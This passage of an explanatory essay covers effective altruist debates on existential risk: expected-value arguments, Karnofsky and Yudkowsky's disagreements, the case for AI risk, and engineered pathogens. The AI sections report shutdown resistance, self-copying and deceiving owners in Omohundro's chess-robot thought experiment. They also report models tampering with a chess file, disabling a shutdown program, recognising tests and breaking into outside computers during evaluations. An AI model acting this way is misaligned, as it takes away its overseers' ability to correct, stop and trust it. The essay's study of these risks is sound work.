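10,000,000 years × 100,000,000 births × 1/100,000,000 = 10,000,000 expected lives

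On this estimate, a donation to the research does ten thousand times as much expected good as one to the charity. Including people who might live around other stars, as Beckstead does, would make that ratio another thousand times larger. The charity would do more good only if a future life counted for less than about a ten-thousandth of a present one, or if the donation to research lowered the risk by less than about one in a trillion. People also disagree about whether such small probabilities should guide giving.

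In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an early plan for his thesis, Beckstead wrote that if he relaxed his premises significantly, the far future would matter much less and causes such as health in developing countries would become more pressing.

### People who might never exist

One objection to this argument is that it counts people who might never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, no child has lost anything. Likewise, if humanity went extinct, the people who would have lived over the next billion years would lose nothing, because they would never exist.

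Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed. Bostrom estimated that it would take an average of 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a loss he considered roughly comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. He wrote that someone with this view should consider preventing extinction very important, but not more important than everything else. He added that the stakes would rise enormously if some people now alive might live to enjoy the settlement of space, but then how soon it happened would matter as well as safety.

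The person-affecting view has some appeal even for its critics. Beckstead granted that curing ten blind people seems better than paying couples to have ten extra children, even though the children would gain a whole life as well as sight. But he thought the strict version of the view was badly wrong about extinction. He imagined everyone on Earth cheerfully agreeing to have no children and being slightly better off for it. The strict view implies that the resulting extinction would be nothing to regret.

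People who hold the view usually also think it is bad to create a child who will only suffer. But if miserable future lives make an outcome worse and happy ones never make it better, then a future in which nearly everyone flourishes and a very few suffer terribly is worse than no future.

A more moderate view gives possible people some weight, but less than other people. At half weight, the ten million lives above count as five million, and the research is still much the better choice. Beckstead argued against much lower weights because they would justify sparing people today from a disease by letting it strike many more people later.

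These are good reasons to doubt the strict view, but they rely on the reader sharing Beckstead's reactions to invented cases. He argued earlier in the thesis that intuitions about the value of shaping the far future are unreliable. Someone who feels no loss at the thought of a peaceful, voluntary extinction can fairly ask why Beckstead's intuition should count for more than their own.

Mogensen argues in *What does the future ask of us?* that, given some further assumptions, the far future can be overwhelmingly important even if extra happy lives add no value. Beckstead began a short outline of his own case with ordinary conservation. Leaving resources for later generations clearly matters, and seems to matter more the more people there will be. But conservationists assume that those people will exist, so their reasons for making future lives better do much less to show that there must be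 future lives.

### Doubts about a long and happy future

Others doubt the forecast. Beckstead defended his 1 per cent figures by arguing that nobody knows enough to be 99 per cent sure that humanity won't last a billion years. Karnofsky found this kind of reasoning absurd. In a January 2014 conversation with Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, he complained that people constantly go from having no idea whether something will happen to giving it at least a one in a thousand chance (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). Yudkowsky agreed that this was a mistake. Not knowing whether something will happen may be a reason to avoid extreme confidence, but it doesn't justify any particular probability.

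Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about how confident to be that humanity would spread through space. Yudkowsky thought it would if things went moderately well, because known physics allowed a civilisation to take stars apart and use them. Karnofsky raised the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations if they can feasibly spread. He suspected that well-informed technical people would be less confident than Yudkowsky, and both men thought that asking some would be a good test. The figure of ten million lives above doesn't depend on whether humanity can spread through space, unless we see no other civilisations because they usually die out early.

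A long future might also be a bad one. Bostrom assumed that its people would have lives worth living, because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide the minimum conditions. But it might not provide them, just as people today could treat farm animals far better than they do. Anyone who expects the future to contain great misery has less reason to prolong it and more reason to change it. One advantage of Beckstead's broader goal is that it includes such changes.

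Karnofsky doubted that value keeps adding up as the number of people grows. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it, the dirt being today's suffering. He very much wanted it cleaned off, but thought that making the painting bigger might improve it less and less. Yudkowsky replied that giving people longer lives also makes the painting bigger, and that it is hard to justify caring about health charities without valuing longer lives. Karnofsky answered that treating intestinal worms improves the quality of lives, and that such exotic thought experiments rarely changed his mind. But he accepted that a happy civilisation about a thousand times the size of today's would be better than saving everyone now alive. So he could agree with Parfit that extinction would be far worse than the deaths it caused, without thinking that each extra billion future people who would never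 live made it worse by the same amount.

### If the danger never passes

The comparison above assumed some chance that humanity would be safe for a very long time after this century. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad asks what follows if later centuries are just as dangerous as this one. His argument was published after the debates of 2007 to 2016, but it applies to the calculations made in them.

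Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century. A humanity that gets through this century would complete four more on average. Removing all of this century's risk therefore has a one in five chance of gaining five centuries, this one and the next four, which comes to one expected century. If the risk is 10 per cent in every century, there is a one in ten chance of gaining ten centuries, which also comes to one. If *r* is the risk in each century, *v* is the value of a century and *f* is the share of this century's risk that someone removes, then:

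value of the cut = *f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

The level of risk does not change the value of a given effort to prevent extinction, because a greater danger makes the effort more likely to save humanity but leaves a shorter future to save. In a summary for the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Thorstad adds that under many other assumptions, a high risk greatly reduces the value of preventing extinction.

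With a permanent risk of 20 per cent, the research in the worked comparison gains 400 years instead of 10 million. That amounts to 400 expected future lives, or 470 including people now alive, which is fewer than the charity's 1,000. Arguing that humanity is in great danger may therefore weaken the case for trying to reduce that danger.

Thorstad thinks the only viable way out is what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Beckstead had already written that if a long future is possible, humanity must be able to reach such a state, perhaps through better surveillance technology or political institutions. Settling many planets would also help, because killing everyone would then take several separate disasters or a cosmic one. Replying to Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) also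 suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer". Distance would protect settlers from an asteroid, but it is less clear that it would protect them from weapons or machines that could follow them.

Thorstad is right that lasting safety is a further claim that needs its own evidence. But someone who reasons by expected value only has to give it some chance of being true. In the worked comparison, that chance would have to be below about one in two million for the charity to be the better choice.

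### Does it matter whether anyone survives?

Karnofsky's main argument in January 2014 was about Parfit's comparison itself. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that the future was worth an enormous number of lives, but he still thought the distinction between a global catastrophe and extinction mattered little.

He drew a curve on a whiteboard to show living standards and human control over the environment. It stayed flat for most of history, then rose sharply with the Industrial Revolution. He marked the level needed to settle the stars far above it, then drew a catastrophe that sent the curve back down. He said that nobody really knows why growth took off, and that it may have needed an unusual mix of cooperation, scientific culture and respect for innovation, which a ruined world might never recover. A disaster that left survivors could therefore deprive humanity of its whole future,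 and he said people should find it "about as scary as extinction". The survival of Parfit's last 1 per cent matters so much only if they or their descendants can rebuild.

Karnofsky then drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change. Each showed a large area for global catastrophe and a tiny slice for extinction. The charts looked so alike, and involved so much guesswork, that he saw little point in ranking the two dangers by whether they could kill everyone. Yudkowsky did not dispute the charts, but he thought climate change could end humanity only in some exotic way, such as by starting a war fought with biological weapons or causing a collapse from which nobody recovered.

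Yudkowsky judged an event's importance by its chance of ruining the long-run future, so an event with a 90 per cent chance was 90 times as important as one with a 1 per cent chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could estimate the chances well enough to use it. This disagreement affected what each side studied. About half of GiveWell's short first investigations of possible causes were on global catastrophic risks, but Muehlhauser thought that most of these risks were already known not to matter to the long-run future.

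The disagreement was partly about definitions. In his summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Karnofsky explains that he had taken "existential risk" to mean something that would kill everyone more or less at once. The others were using Bostrom's definition, which also covers a collapse without recovery. They disagreed on substance too, but Karnofsky's position there was weaker than his curve suggested. When Muehlhauser asked about the chance of another industrial revolution if only 10,000 people were left, Karnofsky called it fairly likely. If survivors of a catastrophe would recover nine times out of ten, extinction would destroy ten times as much of the expected future as that catastrophe.

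He had more success with his complaint about "Astronomical Waste". People kept citing the essay to him as proof that existential risk was the top cause, although Bostrom had not discussed whether the cause was neglected. Yudkowsky reread it and found no errors, but agreed that it needed a caveat that charities working directly on preventing extinction might not be the best way to prevent it.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Bostrom's choice of safety over speed. Karnofsky thought that faster progress was safer, because more people work on protection than on destruction, and a shorter dangerous period gives the destructive ones less time to succeed by chance. Yudkowsky answered that governments and donors rarely pay for protection until something has gone badly wrong. He argued that if biotechnology advanced faster, the first homemade virus to escape would do more damage and leave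 less time to prepare for the next. Neither had evidence to settle this, and the answer could well differ from one technology to another.

In emails later that year, Karnofsky admitted that GiveWell had been "somewhat tight-lipped and ambiguous" about the value of the far future (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, 2014). He said this was because his view was hard to explain, not because of public relations. We have only his word for the reason, but the painting and the pie charts do show that his view was hard to explain.

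By then the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Karnofsky told the others that existential risks were "a great opportunity" with far too little funding, and that GiveWell would probably do something about them. Yudkowsky could imagine charities ending malaria and poor countries growing rich, and then an AI transforming the Earth overnight into something nobody would value. Karnofsky thought advanced AI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well. Yudkowsky asked whether their different expectations about AI might explain the whole disagreement, and Karnofsky said it was possible.

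## The argument that advanced AI could end human control of the future

Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that transforms the Earth overnight came from an argument published before he was born. I. J. Good was a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about it, and began the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. But he also wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

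The early effective altruists often met the idea through the Singularity Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, a short introduction to the Institute's work, begins with Good's idea and gives the Institute's aim as preventing a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, made the case at length in a book that Bostrom co-edited. In the same year the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why even a trivial goal might lead a machine to do harm. Bostrom brought these ideas together in his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. The argument makes four claims:

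- Machines may one day greatly exceed human ability.
- A very able machine could have almost any goal.
- Most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
- Progress may be too fast for people to correct their mistakes.

If all four are true, people could build a machine whose goals conflict with their own and then find that they can't stop it.

### A robot that only plays chess

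Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. He told an audience that chess machines could be dangerous after another speaker, Ron Arkin, ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some of them might prefer to hear about chess machines (Self-Aware Systems, *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*, 2009).

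To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot scores each plan by how many good games it expects to play over the next year. It plays ten a day, or 3,650 a year, but there is a one in five chance that its owner will switch it off for good after six months. That possibility lowers the expected total by 365, to 3,285. If the robot spends a day disabling the switch, it loses only ten games and can expect 3,640, so that plan scores higher. Breaking into two more computers and running copies of itself on them would score higher still, because it would play three times as many games.

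The robot's score doesn't include the owner's wishes, so the robot can resist being switched off without fearing death or disliking its owner. The owner could subtract a thousand games from the robot's score if it touches the switch, but then the robot might do better by tricking the owner into leaving it on.

The robot would also have a reason to protect its goal. A machine that judges every plan by its present goal will usually give a low rating to a plan to change that goal. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot resists a change that would make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. There are exceptions, though, and a system that had become very poor might accept payment to change its goals.

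In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that the example made some audience members stand up, red in the face, and scream at him. He thought the logic was simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to understand. The logic is simple, but the example depends on all four claims. A robot that understands only chessboards will never try to break into a computer, and an owner who notices the problem early can unplug the robot.

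### How far could machines surpass us?

In a draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that people underestimate intelligence because the word makes them think of Einstein rather than humans in general. On a scale that starts with the amoeba, the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point. He answered the claim that intelligence is no match for guns or money by pointing out that humans needed intelligence to invent guns and to use money. Humans began with poor teeth and claws, and nothing about them would have suggested to other animals that they would one day drive tanks.

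Karnofsky offered a less frightening comparison in 2012. He pointed out that humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, yet many mosquitoes remain. He thought humans might prefer to negotiate with them if they could. This is a fair warning against assuming that the more intelligent side always wins quickly. But mosquitoes are small, numerous and quick to breed, and humans have wiped out many larger animals without particularly trying to.

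Neither comparison shows that anyone can build a machine far more able than a person. Progress in AI since then is better evidence. By October 2026, AI systems were solving research-level mathematics problems and writing much of the code at the companies that made them, although they still needed a lot of help with open-ended research. The claim that such a machine can be built was speculative when Karnofsky was evaluating the Singularity Institute, and it now looks much stronger.

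### Would a clever machine have good aims?

Yudkowsky thought that picturing a very intelligent machine as a kind of person led many people to hope it would be wise enough to treat humans well. He compared this to old science fiction magazines that showed insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists found the women attractive and assumed that every mind would share their taste. Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine a map of all possible minds, with humans in one tiny circle and few minds like ours anywhere else.

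He also warned against assuming that an AI would do something just because it could. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but this doesn't mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He called this mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. Pessimists can make it too, because an AI that could wipe out humanity might have no reason to do so. In a comment printed with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen took the fallacy to include any confident prediction of utopia or disaster from superhuman AI.

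Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Few critics deny this outright. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) answered Yudkowsky's argument point by point. He found some of it too full of jargon to judge, but agreed that AIs are not automatically nice.

Yudkowsky described two ways people could fail to build the nice AI they wanted. In a technical failure, they misunderstand their own code, so the machine doesn't do what they intended. In a philosophical failure, the machine does what they intended, but they were wrong about what to aim for. A clever machine would not necessarily correct either mistake. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. Similarly, a machine could understand that its makers had wanted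 something else and still not want to change itself to match.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the classic argument in a 2018 talk and a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours. He accepted that a highly intelligent machine with a harmful goal was possible, but argued that this doesn't tell us how likely people are to build one, because engineers don't choose goals at random. One of Yudkowsky's own examples supports this point, since almost no arrangement of the atoms in a Toyota Corolla makes a working car, yet Toyota makes working cars all the time.

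Garfinkel also thought the classic argument separated a machine's ability from its goals too sharply. Developers usually improve both together. If a cleaning robot reduced dust by throwing out the furniture, its makers would have to fix its goals before anyone would buy it, and they would learn something by doing so. He still thought the risk was worth working on, but he wanted better arguments for it.

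Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, give Garfinkel's side some support. They can usually tell what people mean, and their developers train them to be helpful as well as clever, so the old picture of a machine that follows a badly worded order literally is less convincing. But a system can understand what people want without having the same goals. Bostrom had also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once nobody can correct it. Garfinkel's cleaning robot fails where its makers can see the problem, which helps them correct it. A system that recognises a test might not fail so visibly, and in 2025 Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models often recognised when it was being tested. It remains hard to deny that a clever machine *could* have bad goals, but this is much weaker evidence that disaster is likely than early defenders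 of the argument suggested.

### Power as a means to other ends

Machines with different final goals may pursue many of the same things along the way, such as computing power, materials, and their own survival. Bostrom called this "instrumental convergence". Yudkowsky usually illustrated it with a machine that makes paperclips, which could use the atoms in people's bodies as material even though it doesn't hate anyone. Omohundro thought of these shared drives in economic terms. A machine can ignore them, but it will then do less well at achieving its goal.

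*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Dutch machine ethics project Responsible Intelligent Systems, disputes this step. It argues that a chess program searches among chess moves and that its goal has no meaning outside that search. A faster computer would therefore only help the program find better moves, and the program could never discover that it should break into a bank.

This is right about ordinary chess programs, and many popular accounts of AI risk overlook it. The obvious reply, made on the same page, is that a program might search among actions in a wider world. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several language models to beat a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer they were playing on. The models could search among computer commands as well as chess moves, and some tried to win by altering the file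 that recorded the positions of the pieces.

In another Palisade test that year, models worked through mathematics problems until a program was due to shut down the computer. Some disabled the program so they could keep working. OpenAI's o3 model occasionally did this even after the researchers told it to allow the shutdown.

These results make Omohundro's argument look less fanciful, but they don't show that the models had any lasting wish to survive. Their training had rewarded them for finishing tasks, and a shutdown would have kept them from finishing one. Omohundro predicted something close to this, although his robot planned for its whole future, while these models were trying to finish a short exercise in an artificial setting.

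### How fast could an AI improve itself?

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online in late 2008 how quickly AI would progress, and later collected their exchanges. Yudkowsky thought one AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected improvements to spread among many competing groups, as they had in earlier economic revolutions.

The speed matters because people usually learn to control a technology by making mistakes with it. If the first dangerous AI takes ten years to become powerful, they may have time to correct it. If it takes a weekend, they may not. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expressed the problem as a fraction:

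rate of improvement = effort put into improving the AI ÷ difficulty of improving it further

Once an AI does its own research, the research effort grows as the AI becomes more able. Suppose the effort doubles whenever the AI's ability doubles, and the first doubling takes a year. If the difficulty stays the same, every later doubling also takes a year. If the difficulty doubles each time, the next doublings take two years, four years and eight years. If the difficulty halves each time, they take six months, three months and so on, and the AI's ability grows without limit before the end of the second year. Physical limits would prevent this in practice, but perhaps not before the AI was far beyond human control.

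Yudkowsky thought that an AI was unlikely to improve itself gradually. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes his view that the process should "either flatline or blow up", since gradual growth would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. But many different laws of diminishing returns would allow gradual growth. If the difficulty of further improvement rises more slowly than the AI's ability, improvement continues for a long time without stopping or exploding.

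Even people who expected an intelligence explosion knew of possible obstacles. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, published in 2011 by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, responds to a list of them by the futurist Anders Sandberg. At a workshop, Sandberg had been struck by how confident some people were about the speed of AI self-improvement.

Thorstad later made a more thorough case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find, citing economists' estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A single step that nobody can speed up, such as building a factory or waiting for an experiment, can also slow research. And large increases in computing power have often brought only modest improvements in what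 a program can do. Thorstad concludes that anyone who predicts an explosion needs much stronger evidence than Good, Bostrom or others have provided.

His evidence comes mostly from research done by people, and it takes about twenty years to raise and educate a new researcher. An AI that does research could be copied in minutes if there were enough computers to run the copies. Copying might overcome the shortage of researchers, but it wouldn't supply the computers or make the experiments run faster.

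Muehlhauser argued in 2012 that AI could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. He wrote that machines would eventually do most tasks, and that they would not necessarily do things people like. He thought a sudden change was possible even without self-improvement. If the world already had plenty of computers when someone wrote the right software, one AI could become ten billion as fast as people could copy it. But he thought even a slow transition could go badly, and most of Thorstad's objections do not refute this version of the argument.

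By October 2026 AI was helping to build AI, but nobody had seen this cause a self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic reported that its models wrote most of its new code and led a growing share of its research, while OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities. An index kept by the research group Epoch AI shows that progress sped up in 2024 and then continued at about the same rate. During that time the largest technology companies greatly increased their spending on data centres. If the rate of progress stays level while the money and computing power behind it grow so quickly, each further improvement is probably getting harder, as Thorstad would expect. The figures can't show what will happen if AI systems take over the research that people still do.

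### What Karnofsky objected to in 2012

Karnofsky's 2012 post about the Singularity Institute also raised three objections to the institute's ideas. He still thought that an extremely powerful AI acting on its own would probably be a disaster, so the objections were not a general denial that AI is dangerous.

One of Karnofsky's objections was to the Institute's proposed solution, a "Friendly AI" whose goals would fit human values. He imagined that the Institute had designed one, proved it safe, and asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the proof. He still put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90 percent. He quoted a LessWrong commenter, Wei Dai, who noted that cryptographers still make mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice. The proof might contain an error or use the wrong definition of safety, or the AI might have a false picture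 of the world that nobody noticed until the AI had changed a great deal. Switching on such a machine without experiments would mean placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

This point accepts the argument that advanced AI is dangerous and implies that the danger is even greater. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI might be too hard for anyone to build, or even an incoherent idea, but said that building powerful AI without trying to make it friendly would be worse still. That is a good answer if the only choice is between a careful agent and a careless one, but Karnofsky thought there was another choice.

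He also objected that the Institute's story was too specific. It relied on a sudden jump to an AI that surpassed people at everything, whereas ordinary programs were already overtaking people at one task after another. These programs might change the world so much that any earlier theory of friendliness became useless. Programmers also often couldn't tell a program's intelligence from its helpfulness. They judged Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical. He was disputing the claims about speed and goals, and Garfinkel later made a similar case in more detail.

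Muehlhauser replied that the Institute wanted experts who could study whatever kind of AI people ended up building. This made the Institute's plans less dependent on one prediction about the future, but harder for a donor to test. Karnofsky has turned out to be about half right. AI did arrive through products that millions of people used, and the mathematical theory that the Institute wanted played little part in building them. But the problem of giving AI the right goals remains relevant, and AI companies now employ teams to work on it.

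### A route planner or a driver

Karnofsky's best-known objection depended on the difference between a tool, which only gives advice, and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic, shows the best one, and lets the driver decide whether to follow it or ask for another. Because the program isn't designed to make the car go anywhere, deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

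Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions. Both kinds of AI begin by working out which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action. He thought that nearly all software already worked as a tool or could easily do so, and that a very intelligent tool could help people study safety before they built any agents.

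The claim that an advanced AI would seek resources and resist shutdown assumes that it acts to achieve a goal. Omohundro's robot resists its owner for that reason, but a chess program that only prints its recommended move has no reason to resist being turned off. Karnofsky complained that Omohundro had simply defined artificial intelligence as a system that tries to accomplish goals by acting in the world.

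Karnofsky knew of several replies. Some people thought an AI would have to gather data, which could involve dangerous actions, but he said a tool could work with the data it had and suggest what else to collect. Others thought it would need to rewrite itself and would become an agent in the process. He saw no reason why a tool couldn't improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop. Others expected someone to build an agent to gain power over their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would probably ignore the Institute's safety theory too, so the world would need security measures to stop them.

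In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that tool AI sounded simple only when described in English. Google Maps doesn't check every route, and an AI solving harder problems could check only a tiny fraction of the possible plans, so it would need its own ways of inventing good ones. Mathematicians and computer scientists needed about thirty years and a great deal of computing to show that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. An AI that could outdo people at such problems might have to do original research and write new programs, which planning a route doesn't require.

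It would also be hard to explain the AI's recommendations to the user. A chess computer's full reason for moving a pawn may be a tree of billions of possible moves. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence that it predicts will cure cancer, doctors may have no way to check the prediction. Programmers could tell the AI to choose plans that people understand, or to make its predictions as accurate as possible, but these instructions could cause other problems. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself. This gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

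Yudkowsky also argued that most software acts directly instead of giving people advice, though people mainly notice the programs that communicate with them. Computers move data around their memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without a person's approval. Trading programs buy and sell shares far too quickly for a person to approve each order.

He was less persuasive when he defended the Institute's failure to discuss tools by listing famous scientists and novelists who hadn't thought of them either. That may excuse the Institute, but it doesn't make the idea bad. His other examples show that a tool could be dangerous, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent with the same ability. A doctor who gets strange advice from a tool can at least ask someone else before acting on it.

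Muehlhauser replied that agents would be powerful and profitable, so even if six teams carefully built tools, the seventh might build an agent. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had not claimed tools would solve everything.

In 2016 the independent writer Gwern Branwen developed this point in an essay called *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that a company whose AI must wait for a person to approve each decision will lose business to one whose AI acts at once. He also thought that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because an AI that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time will learn more than one that waits for people to choose. So even someone who only wanted good advice might get it from a system that had learned by acting. Branwen's argument explains why people might stop using tools even if Karnofsky was right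 that they would be safe.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky had relied on two guesses about advanced AI: that programmers would find it easy to separate advice from action, and that he would be able to look inside a program and see how it reached its conclusions. In his 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, he explained that progress in two kinds of AI had made him doubt both.

In deep learning, programmers give a system many examples and let an automatic procedure adjust millions of numbers until its answers improve. They don't write out the steps by which the system solves a problem, and nobody can read the numbers as they would an ordinary program. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward for those that work. Karnofsky thought this might make an agent much easier and faster to build than a tool, because the system learns by acting from the start.

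In 2012 he had thought it possible but unlikely that he was wrong about both guesses. In 2016 he still thought that tools had some potential. It also mattered that he hadn't seen AI researchers use his argument when they criticised *Superintelligence*. He would have expected them to use it if the argument explained their earlier lack of interest.

The success of deep learning was also awkward for Yudkowsky, who in his 2006 draft had compared the early enthusiasm for neural networks to alchemy. But he had also warned that people might build an AI by piling up effective methods without understanding how the whole system worked, and then trust it to be friendly. That warning describes today's AI better than either Karnofsky's readable route planner or the Institute's mathematically proven design.

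### Agents outside the laboratory

For a few years, language models seemed to show that both Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were wrong. The models could write essays, translate, and explain physics, which made them far more general than the specialised tools Karnofsky had in mind. But they mostly answered questions, and they showed little sign of steadily pursuing a goal, as Yudkowsky thought a powerful intelligence would need to do.

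By 2026 companies had turned many of the same models into agents that could use a computer, write and run programs, and work for hours with little supervision. Users can still ask an agent to get approval for every step, but much of its value comes from working without waiting for approval. People often let the models act even when they could have used them only for advice. Muehlhauser and Branwen predicted this better than Karnofsky did in 2012.

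Some agents also did things nobody had authorised. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. In Anthropic's case, people had set up the tests incorrectly, so the models were not solely at fault. METR, a research group that investigated OpenAI's case, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. That resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into other machines to help it achieve a narrow goal. OpenAI's case is much weaker evidence that such systems will try to take control of the world.

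The companies could still stop their agents, and OpenAI paused some of its training while it improved its safeguards. People could therefore still correct their mistakes, but they found these only after the agents had broken in.

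## The argument that engineered pathogens could threaten human survival

Concern about engineered pathogens met less ridicule than concern about AI, mainly because people already knew that disease could kill on a huge scale. The influenza of 1918 killed more than 50 million people, smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many during the twentieth century, and the Black Death killed over a quarter of Europe's population. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, began with these figures when they tried to estimate the chance that biological weapons would wipe out humanity. Those worried about pathogens could start with this history and add only that people might engineer a worse disease, while those worried about AI had to start by describing a machine that nobody had built.

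In most years of the last century, at least one government was running a biological weapons programme, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000. During the Second World War, Japan attacked Chinese towns with biological weapons, and one attack started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Governments also came to see natural disease as a security problem. In February 2000, the US National Security Council declared HIV/AIDS a threat to national security, the first disease it had described this way, as Koblentz recounts in *Biosecurity Reconsidered*.

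Biosecurity already had scientists, budgets and an international treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. The US government planned to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017. By contrast, Karnofsky had found little expert support for the Singularity Institute's worries about AI.

This made the subject respectable, but a field with that much money is hardly neglected. 80,000 Hours replies in *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* that few people in the field work specifically on engineered pandemics or the very worst outcomes, perhaps partly because few of them thought a disease could end humanity. Their concern was good evidence that pandemics are dangerous, but effective altruists needed further arguments to show that a pandemic could be an existential risk.

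### Experiments that alarmed other scientists

Some of those arguments came from published experiments in which scientists altered or rebuilt viruses. Nouri and Chyba discussed several of these experiments in a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

In 2001 an Australian team looking for a way to control mouse plagues reported that it had accidentally made mousepox far deadlier. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox that doesn't infect people. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the work showed that an altered virus could kill every infected animal and make a vaccine ineffective. Some critics thought the team should have kept the result secret. The team's defenders said other scientists needed to know such an accident was possible.

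The following year, a team at the State University of New York announced that it had built poliovirus in the laboratory. Nouri and Chyba pointed out that even if the World Health Organization eradicated polio, a laboratory could now bring it back. Some members of Congress criticised the journal *Science* for publishing the work, while many virologists were not surprised that the virus could be built.

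American government scientists and their colleagues rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. An official biosecurity advisory board reviewed the work before publication and supported it, because understanding the old virus could help doctors prepare for a new one. Kurzweil, the inventor whom the Singularity Institute's supporters had cited as a backer, and the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in the *New York Times* that publishing the virus's genome was extremely foolish.

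The dispute over H5N1 influenza was the most public. This bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 a Dutch group and an American group each found that altered versions could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human influenza. The advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details, then changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, then relaxed the funding restriction in 2017.

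In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), Rees, who was then Britain's Astronomer Royal, and Pinker, a psychologist, wrote that this work had made the virus both more virulent and more transmissible, and that doing so had proved surprisingly easy. That claim is stronger than what the Dutch group reported. Its altered virus spread between ferrets through the air, which was worrying, but none of the ferrets that caught it that way died.

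In 2018 a team in Edmonton, Canada, reported that it had synthesized horsepox, an extinct virus. The result implied that someone could also make smallpox. Some scientists questioned the reasons for doing the work, and others thought the team should not have published it even if the work was justified. The synthesis came too late to explain why effective altruists had become worried about pathogens, but it showed that the earlier results were not isolated.

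Highly trained teams did all of this work, and none intended harm. They showed that people could change what a virus does and recreate one that no longer existed in nature, but not that anyone could make a virus that would kill everyone.

### Could people do worse than nature?

Natural diseases have had a very long time to wipe out humanity, and none has. One explanation is that a virus that kills its host quickly has less time to reach another, so milder strains often spread further. This is only a tendency, and some diseases remain very deadly. Still, Ord calculates from how long humans and similar species have survived that natural causes carry no more than a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction per century.

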